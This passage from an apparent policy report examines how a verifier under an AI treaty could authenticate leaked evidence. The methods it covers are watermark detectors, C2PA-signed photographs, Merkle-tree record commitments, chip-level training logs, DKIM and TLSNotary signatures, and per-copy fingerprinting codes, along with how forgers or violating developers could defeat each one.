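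Several detectors together produce more false alarms than one. At present, a verifier has to ask each provider in turn. If it consults ten, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, about 10% of unmarked texts will test positive on at least one detector. The EU code requires signatories to make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027, which will save time but will not reduce false alarms. The verifier can reduce them by requiring a higher score for a positive result, but it will then miss more watermarks.

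An AI treaty adds a conflict of interest, because the company that operates the detector may also be the accused. If a leak concerns Anthropic, for example, only Anthropic can test it for Claude's mark. Submitting the text would show the company what had leaked and might help it identify the leaker, and the verifier would have to trust the company to report the result truthfully. The EU code allows providers to supply a tool that runs on the user's computer, which would keep the leak private. But with green lists or SynthID's text version, the key that finds a mark can also create one, so a company has good reason not to share it. A treaty could instead require developers to deposit their keys with a body that neither side controls.

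## Signed recordings from cameras and other attested devices

Detectors and watermarks look for signs that a machine made a file, so an honest leaker who passes both checks has still proved very little. A camera that signs each photograph as it takes it offers evidence in the leaker's favour. Most cameras that do this follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Nikon and Sony. AI companies attach the same kind of data to generated images, so a verifier has to read the data, not just check that it is there.

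### From the sensor to the checker

When an employee photographs a hall of servers with a C2PA camera, the camera computes a hash of the image and lists it with other information, such as the camera model and perhaps the location. It signs the list with a secret key, which a well-designed device keeps in a chip that never releases it. The camera then embeds the list and signature in the image file as a package called a manifest.

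The manifest also contains a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a certain product. A second authority may vouch for the first, and the chain has to end at an authority that the checking software already trusts. Web browsers have used the same arrangement for decades (C2PA, 2025).

The checking software recomputes the hash, tests the signature and follows the chain of certificates. The C2PA specification calls a manifest "valid" if it is unchanged since signing and its certificate was in date and not revoked. A manifest is "trusted" only if the certificate also traces back to an authority on the checker's list. The difference matters because anyone can sign a picture with a certificate they made themselves.

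If the employee later crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds a second signed manifest that describes the crop and refers to the first. Ordinary software adds no second manifest, and after the crop the first is either missing or contains a hash that no longer matches the picture.

A trusted manifest is good evidence that a certain type of device signed exactly these pixels. If an independent time-stamping authority has countersigned it, the signature must have existed by the time of the countersignature. A device can also supply its own signing time, but that doesn't count as proof under the specification. The manifest doesn't show that the scene was what it appeared to be or that the caption is true, so a correctly signed photograph of a server hall in Nevada can circulate as a photograph of one in Inner Mongolia.

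### Cameras and phones in 2026

Leica signs with a dedicated chip, while most other makers use the camera's ordinary software, according to The Phoblographer. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony now offers its signing service to individual photographers as well. The service covers still images but not video.

C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025 to decide which products qualify for certificates. Manufacturers submit evidence of their product's security, and each certificate records one of two assurance levels, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. To get a certificate, a device may also have to provide hardware-backed attestation, in which a secure chip signs a report on the software the device is running. This lets the authority issuing certificates reject a device that someone has tampered with.

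The levels are less reassuring than they sound. According to Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), applicants in the programme's first phase asserted that they met the requirements without being audited, because audits would have delayed the launch. Google's Pixel Camera app has reached the higher level, but in August 2026 Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with credentials that identified it as an unedited photograph from that app (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). Anyone who gains full control of such a phone can make it sign pictures that its camera never took, and Buchanan argues that no realistic update can fix this on existing Android phones. Requiring a signature from one of these phones still stops a casual forger, but a verifier should assume that an intelligence service could produce one for a fake picture.

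Apple chose a different design for the iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026. In an optional mode called Reference Image, the sensor itself signs the pixels before the phone's operating system receives them, so controlling the operating system should not be enough to forge a picture. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA devices for attaching provenance data only after capture. Apple has a commercial interest in making this criticism, but Buchanan's demonstration supports it. Reference Image is only three months old, though, so attackers have had little time to test it.

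### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Photographers requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera.

Within about a week, a forum user named Adam Horshack found that a fault in the multiple-exposure function could make the camera put a genuine signature on an image it had not taken. The cryptography itself was not broken, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

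Nikon disclosed only "an issue" when it suspended the service, in a notice that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). It later emailed registered customers that it had confirmed a fault in the signing function on 4 September and would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*.

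Neither measure worked completely. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera kept its certificate and could go on signing if its owner didn't synchronise it with Nikon's cloud. Online checkers also continued to accept pictures from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked, even though C2PA's software kit includes code to check for revocation. A treaty verifier would therefore have to run that check itself rather than rely on a public website.

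### What revocation does to honest pictures

Under the C2PA standard, an authority can revoke a camera's signatures from a chosen moment onwards, and earlier ones with a trusted time-stamp stay valid. This works well if the date a key was stolen is known.

The Z6III had its fault from the day the software came out, so no revocation date can separate the genuine pictures from the forged ones. Revocation from 4 September would leave any forgery from the previous eight days valid, but moving the date back to 27 August would also invalidate every genuine photograph from those days. Photographers whose pictures have no independent time-stamp are worse off, because they cannot prove that a picture predates the revocation.

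A verifier should treat a photograph with a revoked signature as unsigned, not as fake. Suppose that 10% of genuine leakers and 1% of forgers can supply a signed photograph. The signature then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability that the leak is genuine from 50% to 91%. If a newly discovered fault means that 10% of forgers can supply one too, the ratio drops to 1 and the probability returns to 50%, the same as before the signature was considered.

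An accused party can use this to discredit a picture without showing that anyone forged it. If it knows which camera the leaker used, it can look for a weakness in that model and publish it. It might also press a manufacturer under its jurisdiction to revoke the certificate. The verifier can protect itself to some extent by having an independent authority time-stamp the file on arrival. A picture time-stamped before the weakness became public is less likely to have been forged by exploiting it.

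Apple's system can revoke a single photograph or all photographs from one sensor, according to passages from Apple's paper reproduced in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). One compromised phone would not discredit the others, although a flaw in the sensor's design presumably would.

### Screens and staged scenes

A forger can also leave the camera untouched and put something false in front of it. The simplest way is to photograph a screen showing a generated picture, and the camera will sign that photograph like any other.

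Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject is three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. Apple's servers run a neural network that scores whether the raw data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. But Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether this catches photographs of screens, which specialist camera apps have checked for in the past. Software developers raised the same objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

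Motion data could also help. When a phone moves sideways, nearby objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, whereas everything on a flat screen shifts together. Software could compare these shifts with the phone's motion sensor readings. Location data might contradict a false caption, but satellite positioning works poorly indoors, and someone who controls the phone can alter the reported position.

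None of this exposes a staged scene. A rented hall full of empty server racks has real depth and can be in the right city. The Russian contractor whose files leaked in 2026 specialised in such staging, and a signed photograph of its vandalism in Paris would have been genuine even though the vandalism was staged.

A test that flags photographs of flat surfaces would also count against many honest leakers. Employees view chat logs and training configurations on screens, and photographing the monitor may be their only way to copy them. The camera would correctly detect a flat screen, but that would not help the verifier determine whether the messages on it were real.

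| Signed recording | What the signature supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a server hall | A camera captured this view | Where the hall is and what the servers compute |
| Photograph of a chat log | A screen or a print showed this text | Whether the named people wrote it |
| Photograph of an invoice | A paper or a screen showed these figures | Whether the supplier issued it |
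| Sound recording of a meeting | A microphone picked up these sounds | Whether people or a loudspeaker produced them |

For documents, the date is often the most useful part of the signature. If the Russian contractor's chat about the French general's forthcoming statement had come as a photograph with an independent time-stamp from January 2025, nobody could have suspected that a forger wrote it after the statement appeared. The time-stamp still could not have shown who wrote the messages.

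### The insider's risk

Classified sites generally ban personal phones and cameras, so a verifier is least likely to get a signed photograph from the places it most wants to see. If 10% of genuine leakers and 1% of forgers can supply a signed photograph, its absence lowers the probability that a leak is genuine only from 50% to 48%. People may still treat the absence as stronger evidence of forgery than it is. The World Privacy Forum warns that a lack of C2PA data can itself reduce trust in a picture.

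A signed photograph may identify the employee who sends it. The specification's example of a manifest includes the camera's details and GPS position. If a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, an investigator could match a leaked photograph to holiday pictures the employee has posted online. Nikon's service also requires registration, so the company has a list of customers that a court or government might demand. C2PA lets people remove some sensitive data, but individual products can override this, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

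A precise time can be just as revealing. Suppose 400 people have access to a server hall, but door records show that only six were inside during the 15 minutes when someone took the photograph. The accused party can then narrow its suspects to six, even if the photograph doesn't reveal which camera took it.

### Whose certificates count

Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would have reason to distrust certificate authorities that the other government could give orders to. A government could order an authority to issue a certificate for a device that doesn't qualify, and every picture from that device would then pass verification.

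The C2PA specification lets users add their own authorities to the standard list, so two states could test the same photograph and agree that it is valid, while only one of them trusts it. To avoid an argument during a crisis, a treaty could include a list of authorities that both sides had approved in advance. A signature would be stronger evidence if authorities on both sides had certified the device, because a forger would then need help from two rivals.

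### Hiding which device took the picture

A C2PA device could protect its owner by using a new key and certificate for every photograph, so that no two photographs share an identifier. The certificate authority might still be able to link the photographs.

Apple's design replaces the phone's signature with one that all users share. The sensor and a security chip first sign the raw data with keys that belong to that phone, producing what Apple calls a digital negative. When the user chooses to "develop" it, Apple's servers check that both keys belong to the same phone, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign it with Apple's own key. An outsider cannot tell whether two finished pictures came from the same phone. Apple says it cannot see the pictures, and it publishes the server software for experts to inspect.

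The phone also uses Apple's time-stamping service to place each photograph between two times. It fetches a token every 15 minutes on average, which proves that the picture is no older than the last token, and requests another after the picture is taken to set the later limit. *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026) adds that these requests hide the phone's internet address from the service. If the phone is offline, the window between the two times widens. This may help a leaker, because a window of two days leaves many more suspects than one of 15 minutes.

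The protection has gaps. The digital negative still carries the phone's own signatures, so a leaker should send only the finished picture. That picture shows everything the sensor captured, including any reflection or name badge that the leaker has removed from the ordinary version. Apple also receives some sensor information and metadata, judging by a test version of the software that 9to5Mac examined. And a Chinese official accused based on such a picture would have to accept an American company's signature.

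### Recorders issued by the verifier

A verifier could avoid commercial devices by issuing its own recorders. Nuclear inspectors already install their own sealed cameras at declared facilities. The C2PA specification would allow this because checking software can keep a private list of individual certificates that its user trusts.

The accused party would then suspect the verifier of forging recordings or of hiding a transmitter in the device. One remedy is to build each recorder with two signing chips, one from each side, and to accept only recordings that both have signed. The verifier could also bring, say, ten identical recorders and let the host pick one at random for use and dismantle the other nine. If the verifier had tampered with one of them, the host would have a nine in ten chance of dismantling it, and would catch the tampering if dismantling reveals it.

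Such recorders suit inspectors, whose presence the host has agreed to. They are of little use to an employee at a secret site, because a device that only the verifier issues would identify its owner as an informant. They would work better in the secured office that Baker and colleagues propose, where the verifier could record an employee's testimony. If the accused party later called the recording a deepfake, the verifier could show that it was real. To protect the witness, the verifier could disguise the face and voice, sign the edited version with a description of the changes, and keep the original sealed. Other governments would then have to rely on the verifier's assurance that a real employee was speaking.

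## Committed records and tamper-evident logs

An employee who leaks a memo cannot sign it with the developer's key, but a treaty could require the developer to make its documents verifiable before anyone leaks them. Each time the developer's systems saved a training log, a configuration file or a message, they would compute its hash and send the hash to the verifier. The verifier could not read the record from the hash. If the record later leaked, the verifier would hash the leaked copy and check whether the result matched a hash it had received. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment, because the developer can no longer alter the record without causing a mismatch.

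The idea comes from arms control. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed such commitments in 1990 for declaring military forces in Europe, according to Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). Their system would let the United States and Russia track each other's warheads while keeping most details secret, and their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. It relies on each state to open its commitments when the other side challenges it. Checking a leak requires a somewhat different design, because it has to work without the developer's help.

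### From four records to a million

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d, the developer joins a and b and hashes the pair to get ab, does the same with c and d to get cd, and then hashes ab and cd together. The result, called the root, changes if anyone alters any of the four records.

To prove that C was in the tree, someone supplies C, d and ab. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals the root that the developer lodged, C was among the original records. The proof requires only two hashes besides C, d and ab, and discloses nothing about the content of A, B or D.

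Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among about a million takes 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes.

A verifier that stored only the root would have to request those 20 hashes, usually from the developer, and the request would reveal which record had leaked. The verifier should therefore store the hash of every record. That takes 32 megabytes per million records, or less than 12 gigabytes a year at a million records a day. The root is still useful for convincing third parties. If other governments receive the root on the day the developer lodges it, the verifier cannot secretly add a hash later, and it can prove a match to them by sending 20 hashes, a total of 640 bytes.

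Governments may also distrust each other's hash functions. Perry and Zhukov compute hashes with both the American SHA-256 and a Russian standard and join the results, so a forger would have to break both. A treaty with China could pair SHA-256 with the Chinese standard SM3.

### Short records, copies and dates

A plain hash does not hide a short record. If a record contains only the number of chips in a training run, the verifier can hash every number up to a million within seconds and see which one matches. The developer prevents this by adding a salt, a long random number, to each record before hashing it, so that nobody can test a guess without knowing the salt.

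The salt can also stop a genuine leaked record from matching its commitment. In Perry and Zhukov's system, each country derives its salts from a secret key. If an employee copied a record without its salt, the verifier could not test the record. A treaty log should therefore store the salt inside each record, so that anyone who copies the record also gets the salt.

Copies also have to be exact, because a photograph of a chat log, or a text file with one extra space, has a completely different hash from the original. Perry and Zhukov hash the date, location and other fields of a warhead record separately, so that a country can reveal one field and keep the rest secret. Chat software could do the same with the text, sender and time of each message, and show the salts on screen as a code. The verifier could then type in the words and the code from a photograph and check whether the hash matches.

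An independent time-stamping service can confirm to other governments when the developer submitted a hash. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, uses such a service to date its Merkle roots, and notes that EU law presumes that roots sealed by a qualified provider have not been altered.

A developer might also pass off an old record as a new one. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) addresses this problem in a scheme for declaring North Korea's nuclear sites. An outsider supplies a random number, and the state includes it in the data it hashes to make its commitment. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the state must have computed the commitment after the outsider supplied it.

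### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, the best-known working example of a tamper-evident log, protects websites against hacked or dishonest certificate authorities, which can vouch for an impostor. Authorities enter the certificates they issue in public logs built as Merkle trees, where a site's owner can look for certificates they never requested. The system now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

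A log's operator can also provide a consistency proof, which shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. This would expose an operator who deleted an entry or showed different people different versions of the log, provided that those people compared roots.

Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate, because major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. An internal memo, by contrast, is just as useful to its readers if nobody logs it. A treaty can use the mathematics of Certificate Transparency, but it needs another way to make developers log their records.

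### Logging by the chips themselves

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips do some of the logging. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work and copy the part of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep the copy, and a hash of it would stay on the chip or go to a server that the verifier trusts. Because the moments are random, the developer could not swap in innocent weights just before a snapshot.

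Inspectors would later read the hashes of model weights from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript of the training run that led to those weights, including the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. To keep the transcript confidential, the developer would first hand over only its hashes, then reveal the contents on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust.

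The number of inspections needed depends mainly on the size of the training run the treaty allows. For example, a developer might have 100,000 H100 chips and a limit of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, about what Google's PaLM model took. A violator that reaches the limit and then does the same amount of computation again within 30 days needs at least 987 chips, or about 1% of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 987 chips will hold at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.94% chance of holding evidence, and inspecting 245 chips gives a 90% chance of finding some. That comes to about 3,000 inspections a year. Shavit calculates that 60 a year would be enough if the limit were 50 times higher.

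One unsolved problem with the scheme is that a developer might construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Inspectors can test a transcript by re-running parts of the training, but researchers have defeated the published methods for this. Shavit suggests that developers also commit to the data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights a chip will record. *OVIG* (2026) uses this idea in a protocol that fixes the starting model, the training data and its order in advance. However, Shavit sees no obvious way to extend early commitments to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. Many chips already sold also lack the necessary security hardware.

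Early commitments would be very useful for checking a leak. If a leaked configuration matched one the developer had committed to before a run, and the run's transcript could be traced to the weights on an inspected chip, the verifier would know that the document was genuine and that someone had used the configuration.

### What a match proves

A forger who has never seen a record and its salt has practically no chance of producing a file that matches. A match therefore shows that the record was in the developer's systems by the logged date. No detector or watermark gives such a clear result, and the verifier doesn't have to judge the writing style or whether an AI model helped with the text.

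A match does not show that the content is true. An employee with a grudge could type a false memo into the developer's document system, wait for the software to log it, and then leak it. The athletic director in the Pikesville case had the access to do something similar at his school. The memo would match the log, and the developer's denial would look like a lie. Logging the account that created each record would give investigators somewhere to start, although accounts can be hacked.

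The developer can also commit to false records in advance. It might log harmless settings for a training run that broke the limit, then reveal the log if anyone accused it. The early date would prove only that the record was made early, not that it was accurate. The developer could also commit to several contradictory versions and later reveal the most convenient one.

Philippe and colleagues offer a good defence against contradictory versions. They divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and give each point exactly one position in the Merkle tree. That position holds either a description of the site or a commitment to "nothing here", so the state cannot declare two versions of the same site. A treaty log could likewise reserve one position for each training run and each numbered message.

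A subtler trick would be to log a false incriminating record, let it leak, and invite inspectors in. They would find nothing, and governments would be slower to believe the next leak. A treaty could discourage this by making it a violation to log a false record on any subject.

### Two sets of books

A leaked file that matches nothing in the log may still be genuine, because a violator has good reason to keep incriminating records out of the log, just as a business evading tax may keep a second set of books.

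The value of a failed match depends on how much of the violator's secret work ends up in the log. The table assumes that, before the check, a leak is as likely to be genuine as forged, that forgeries never match, and that the leaker supplies an exact copy with its salt.

| Share of incriminating records that reach the log | Probability that the leak is genuine if nothing matches |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
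| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

A log that a violator can easily avoid does almost nothing to clear an innocent party. It is unclear whether anything can raise the share towards 95%.

Random audits do little on their own, because an auditor can compare logged records with the underlying files but cannot pick a record that nobody logged. The selection method also matters. Baker and colleagues discuss keeping only records whose hashes fall within a certain range, and warn that a developer could make tiny changes to a record until its hash fell inside or outside that range. It is safer for the verifier to choose records at random after the developer has submitted the hashes.

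Employees know about records that auditors have never seen. Baker and colleagues propose a secured office where employees would read declarations whose hash the verifier can check, while a representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen. On the same visit, an employee could test the log by looking for a message they remember sending. If 1% of messages were missing at random, 300 such checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing message.

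A careful violator, though, would omit the messages of a small, loyal group rather than messages chosen at random, and the group's members would tell the verifier that nothing was missing. It might also send impostors in place of employees who know too much. Baker and colleagues suggest checking visitors against published author lists and testing whether they have the knowledge their jobs require.

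Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia are unlikely to keep a false second database of warheads. Staff who worked from the wrong records might lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might spot the inconsistencies. The argument is weaker for AI, where a misfiled experiment may waste only a few days' work. Still, a secret project of any size needs its own accounts, backups and administrators, and each of these adds witnesses.

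Mandatory logging works better when the verifier can count something physical. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres that keep a registry of what their chips did and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a tool that could supply some of the entries. Engineers submit their training jobs to a platform that records signed hashes during training, so nobody has to trust the engineers to log their own work. Neither arrangement covers data centres or chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

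A treaty could also let the verifier act on a failed match. In the North Korean scheme, the United States could name the coordinates of a suspicious site, and North Korea would have to prove whether its declaration included that site. If the declaration omitted the site, a special inspection would follow. A verifier with a leaked file could name the training run and require the developer to open the corresponding entry. The verifier could ask for 50 unrelated entries at the same time to avoid pointing to the leaker.

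### Signatures on email and web pages

Some records carry signatures that can authenticate leaks, although they were designed for other purposes. Most company mail servers sign outgoing email using DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which helps recipients reject forged senders. The server hashes the message and selected headers, such as the sender and date, and signs the result. The company publishes the matching public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. The signature stays with the message, so it can authenticate a leaked email years later. In 2022, two security experts used DKIM to authenticate thousands of emails on a copy of a hard drive said to be from Hunter Biden's laptop, but they could not verify most of the emails on the drive.

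A valid DKIM signature shows that someone with the domain's key signed the message, but not who sent it, since messages from a hacked account also carry valid signatures. The verifier also needs the right public key, and companies often remove old ones from their DNS records, so it may have to rely on someone else's archive. A developer could also publish its old secret keys, as some cryptographers recommend to protect privacy. Anyone could then forge its old emails, and the real ones would keep their value as evidence only if they had been independently time-stamped before the keys were published.

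An insider may also have trouble providing a signed email. Email between colleagues may never get a signature, because it never leaves the company's system. A screenshot doesn't contain the signature, and forwarding a message usually breaks it, so the leaker has to save the original file with all its headers.

Chat messages and web pages generally have no signature. The encryption protocol TLS lets a browser confirm which server it has reached, but the browser and server then share secret keys for the session. A user could therefore invent a reply and encrypt it exactly as the server would. Tools such as TLSNotary solve this by having a third party, the notary, hold part of the session key. The user has to commit to the server's encrypted reply before being able to read it, and the notary signs that commitment. The user can later reveal one line of the page and hide the rest.

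This proves that a named server sent the data, provided that the notary did not collude with the leaker and no false certificate misdirected the connection. A notary run jointly by two rival governments would be harder to accuse of collusion. The method is most valuable for pages the leaker cannot edit, such as an invoice on a chip supplier's website. For a message on the developer's own chat server, it would prove only that the message was on the server, and the leaker could have planted it there. The leaker also needs special software and a connection to the notary, which an employer that monitors its staff closely might notice or block.

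### Records that outsiders already held

Outsiders sometimes already hold old records that can help check a leak, even though nobody arranged this in advance. In June 2026, Bloomberg used such records to check the files from the Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers thought the files were genuine because of their content and style. These are weak grounds now that language models can imitate both. But some screenshots showed a system for managing 42 websites. Historical DNS data confirmed that all 42 had existed, and almost all had used a single Russian internet address that also appeared in the leaked documents.

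Baker and Bengani call this evidence difficult to falsify, which is true of the DNS data because independent services had collected it before the leak. The screenshots would have been easier to forge, since a forger could have consulted the same data first. DNS Coffee has archived domain records every day since 2011, and anyone can search it by domain or internet address. A forger who knew the Russian address could have looked up which sites used it and made the screenshots match. Checking the screenshots against DNS data rules out a forger who invented the websites. How much more it shows depends on whether outsiders could already have linked those sites to the contractor.

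A patient forger might even create the outside records. The consultancy Ankura analysed DNS activity that seemed to reveal a hidden connection involving the Russian bank Alfa-Bank, and concluded that someone had probably staged it for others to find. Some of Ankura's data came from a law firm representing the bank, so its conclusion needs caution. But such staging is technically easy because anyone can send DNS queries. Registering 42 domains and running websites on them for months takes more effort, though an intelligence service could do it.

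For AI developers, certificate logs may be as useful as DNS data. *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* combined four years of both with internet scans to find attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. Certificates contain server names, so a verifier could search the logs for an unusual name from a leaked configuration file. An entry from before the leak would show that the server name was real, but a forger could have copied it from the public logs. If the search finds nothing, the file may still be genuine, because a secret site can issue its own private certificates, which never appear in public logs.

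## Per-copy fingerprints that authenticate a leak and expose the leaker

An employer can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a document and, if one leaks, look up who received it. Employers use these per-copy fingerprints to catch leakers, but a verifier could also use them to authenticate a leak, because a forger who has never held a real copy is unlikely to guess a pattern that the employer issued.

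### Ways to mark a copy

The simplest method is spacing. According to NDTV, Elon Musk wrote in October 2022 that Tesla had caught a leaker in 2008 by sending everyone what looked like the same email, with either one or two spaces between sentences. Other accounts of the case differ, so the spacing code may never have caught anyone. The Intercept (2022) notes that in a 2015 biography Musk finds the leaker through printer logs, while two news outlets reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier.

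Differences in wording are more durable than differences in spacing because they survive in a photograph or a quotation. In 2009 Musk reportedly sent employees versions of an email that differed in details such as "I am" and "I'm". Tesla's general counsel then apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company, so everyone had his version too.

Even the choice of facts can carry a pattern. *SemTrace* (2026) encodes a string of 0s and 1s as choices between factual statements that a manuscript supports, then looks for those choices in AI-written reviews of the manuscript. An employer could adapt this to trace a memo that a leaker described but did not copy.

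Software can also change the pixels of a picture, or the background of a page on a screen, by amounts too small to notice. A photograph of the screen may then carry the pattern. Many colour laser printers also mark the pages they print. CBS News describes one type of mark as a grid of 15 by 8 yellow dots, repeated across the page, that encodes the time, the date and the printer's serial number. The digital-rights group EFF traces the technology to secret agreements between governments and printer makers, originally to investigate counterfeit money. The dots identify the printer and the time of printing, but the employer needs its own records to identify who printed the page.

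### How many variations are enough

Each two-way choice doubles the number of possible versions. Two choices give four versions, nine give 512, and 20 give 1,048,576. Tesla had fewer than 400 employees in October 2008, so nine choices would have been enough to send each of them a different email.

But nine choices would have been useless for authentication. With 400 of the 512 combinations in use, a forger who knew where the choices were and picked at random would match an issued combination 78% of the time. With 20 choices the forger would succeed about once in 2,600 attempts, and with 40 about once in 2.7 billion. An employer that only wants to find leakers has no reason to use so many, so a treaty that relied on fingerprints as evidence would have to set a minimum number.

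Someone who already has a genuine copy doesn't need to guess the pattern, because changing one figure in a real memo leaves the rest of the pattern in place. *DHMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for language models, takes a positive check to mean only that the text contains marks the issuer authorised, since somebody may have altered the text afterwards. The verifier therefore has to compare the sentence containing the allegation with the text the developer originally issued.

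### When recipients compare copies

Boneh and Shaw point out in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* that recipients can find the marks by comparing their copies and then alter them to hide who leaked. But colluders see only the places where their own copies differ. If two colluders both received "I am", they don't know that a colleague received "I'm".

Boneh and Shaw designed a code that exploits this blind spot. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small version with four recipients and nine two-way choices arranged in three blocks.

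| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The employer scatters the nine places through the document in a secret order, so nobody else knows which block a place belongs to. Only recipient 2's copy has different values in blocks 1 and 2. A group without recipient 2 cannot tell those six places apart, so its changes should affect both blocks about equally. If a leaked copy has far more 1s in block 2 than in block 1, recipient 2 almost certainly took part.

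Blocks of three are too short to be safe. In the published example, the suspect is the recipient whose block is the first with a majority of 1s, so a leaked copy with the pattern 001-011-111 points to recipient 2. But recipients 1 and 3 could have produced that pattern without recipient 2, because their copies differ in all six places of the first two blocks, and by chance they might leave one 1 in block 1 and two in block 2. Longer blocks make such accidents rare, but the length of the whole code grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of colluders.

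Gábor Tardos reduced this growth to the square in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* (2003). For each place in the document, the employer draws a secret probability at random and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. After a leak, it scores how well each recipient's copy agrees with the leaked one, counts unusual agreements more heavily, and accuses everyone above a threshold. With n recipients, of whom at most c collude, a sufficient number of two-way choices is

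m = 100 × c² × ln(n/ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is the highest acceptable probability of accusing any innocent recipient. The probability of missing every colluder is then below ε^(c/4), according to *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009).

For 1,000 recipients and ε = 0.001, the logarithm is about 13.8.

| Colluders | Choices needed | Probability of missing all of them |
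|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,500 | Below 3.2% |
| 5 | 34,500 | Below 0.02% |
| 10 | 138,000 | Below 1 in 30 million |

Later researchers shortened the code. For large numbers of colluders, *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012) gives a constant of π²/2 (about 4.9) for the best version of Tardos's scheme, down from 100, and a minimum of 2 ln 2 (about 1.4) for any code. If ten colluders is enough for those constants to apply, the best version needs about 6,800 choices and any code needs at least about 1,900. A ten-page memo might offer a few hundred places to vary the wording, so its text alone could not withstand ten colluders, but a set of images has room for many more choices.

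The necessary code length also depends on the acceptable error rates. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues found in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a code about five times shorter than Tardos's original achieves typical error rates, partly because distributors can often tolerate missing some colluders. A state willing to risk punishing an innocent employee could use an even shorter code.

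Collusion is less of a problem for authentication, because the verifier only needs to know whether the text comes from issued copies, and a mixture of real copies still carries every mark they share.

### How authentication led to a source

The employer usually holds the only register of its marks, so asking it to authenticate a leak also helps it find the leaker. In a 2017 case, such a request helped investigators find the leaker quickly, though they may not have used any marks.

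On 30 May 2017 The Intercept contacted the US National Security Agency about a top-secret report and gave the agency a copy. The agency confirmed that the report was its own, according to *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* by the FBI agent Justin Garrick (2017). Creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Agency records showed that six people had printed it, and only one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the outlet from a work computer. On 3 June Winner admitted to Garrick that she had removed and mailed the report.

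The published scan also contained printer dots. CBS News reported that Errata Security, a security firm, decoded them and found that the pages were printed on 9 May at 6.20 p.m. But EFF cautions that the affidavit does not mention the dots, so they may have played no part in the arrest.

An AI developer might be able to identify a leaker without seeing the leaked document. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI gives news articles about its internal affairs to a version of ChatGPT with access to company files, Slack messages and email. The chatbot then suggests which files contained the information and who could open them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Still, a verifier that withholds a leaked memo but asks the developer detailed questions about its contents could expose the source.

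Greenpeace Netherlands chose to protect its source even though this made the leak harder to authenticate. In May 2016 it released 248 pages of the draft Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade treaty between the EU and the United States. Greenpeace Netherlands (2016) explained that someone had clearly treated the copies to make them identifiable, so it published a retyped text and kept the originals. Its *About TTIP Leaks* adds that some spelling mistakes might have been deliberate markers.

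Readers therefore had no original to examine. Greenpeace asked them to rely on its comparison with existing documents, made with a group of German news organisations. The Guardian also saw the originals, according to Common Dreams (2016). Statewatch's *EU-USA* recounts that within hours the EU's chief negotiator discussed the leaked positions with journalists as real. That settled whether the leak was authentic, but a state accused of breaking an AI treaty would have good reason to call a leaked text fake.

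### Checking a mark without naming anyone

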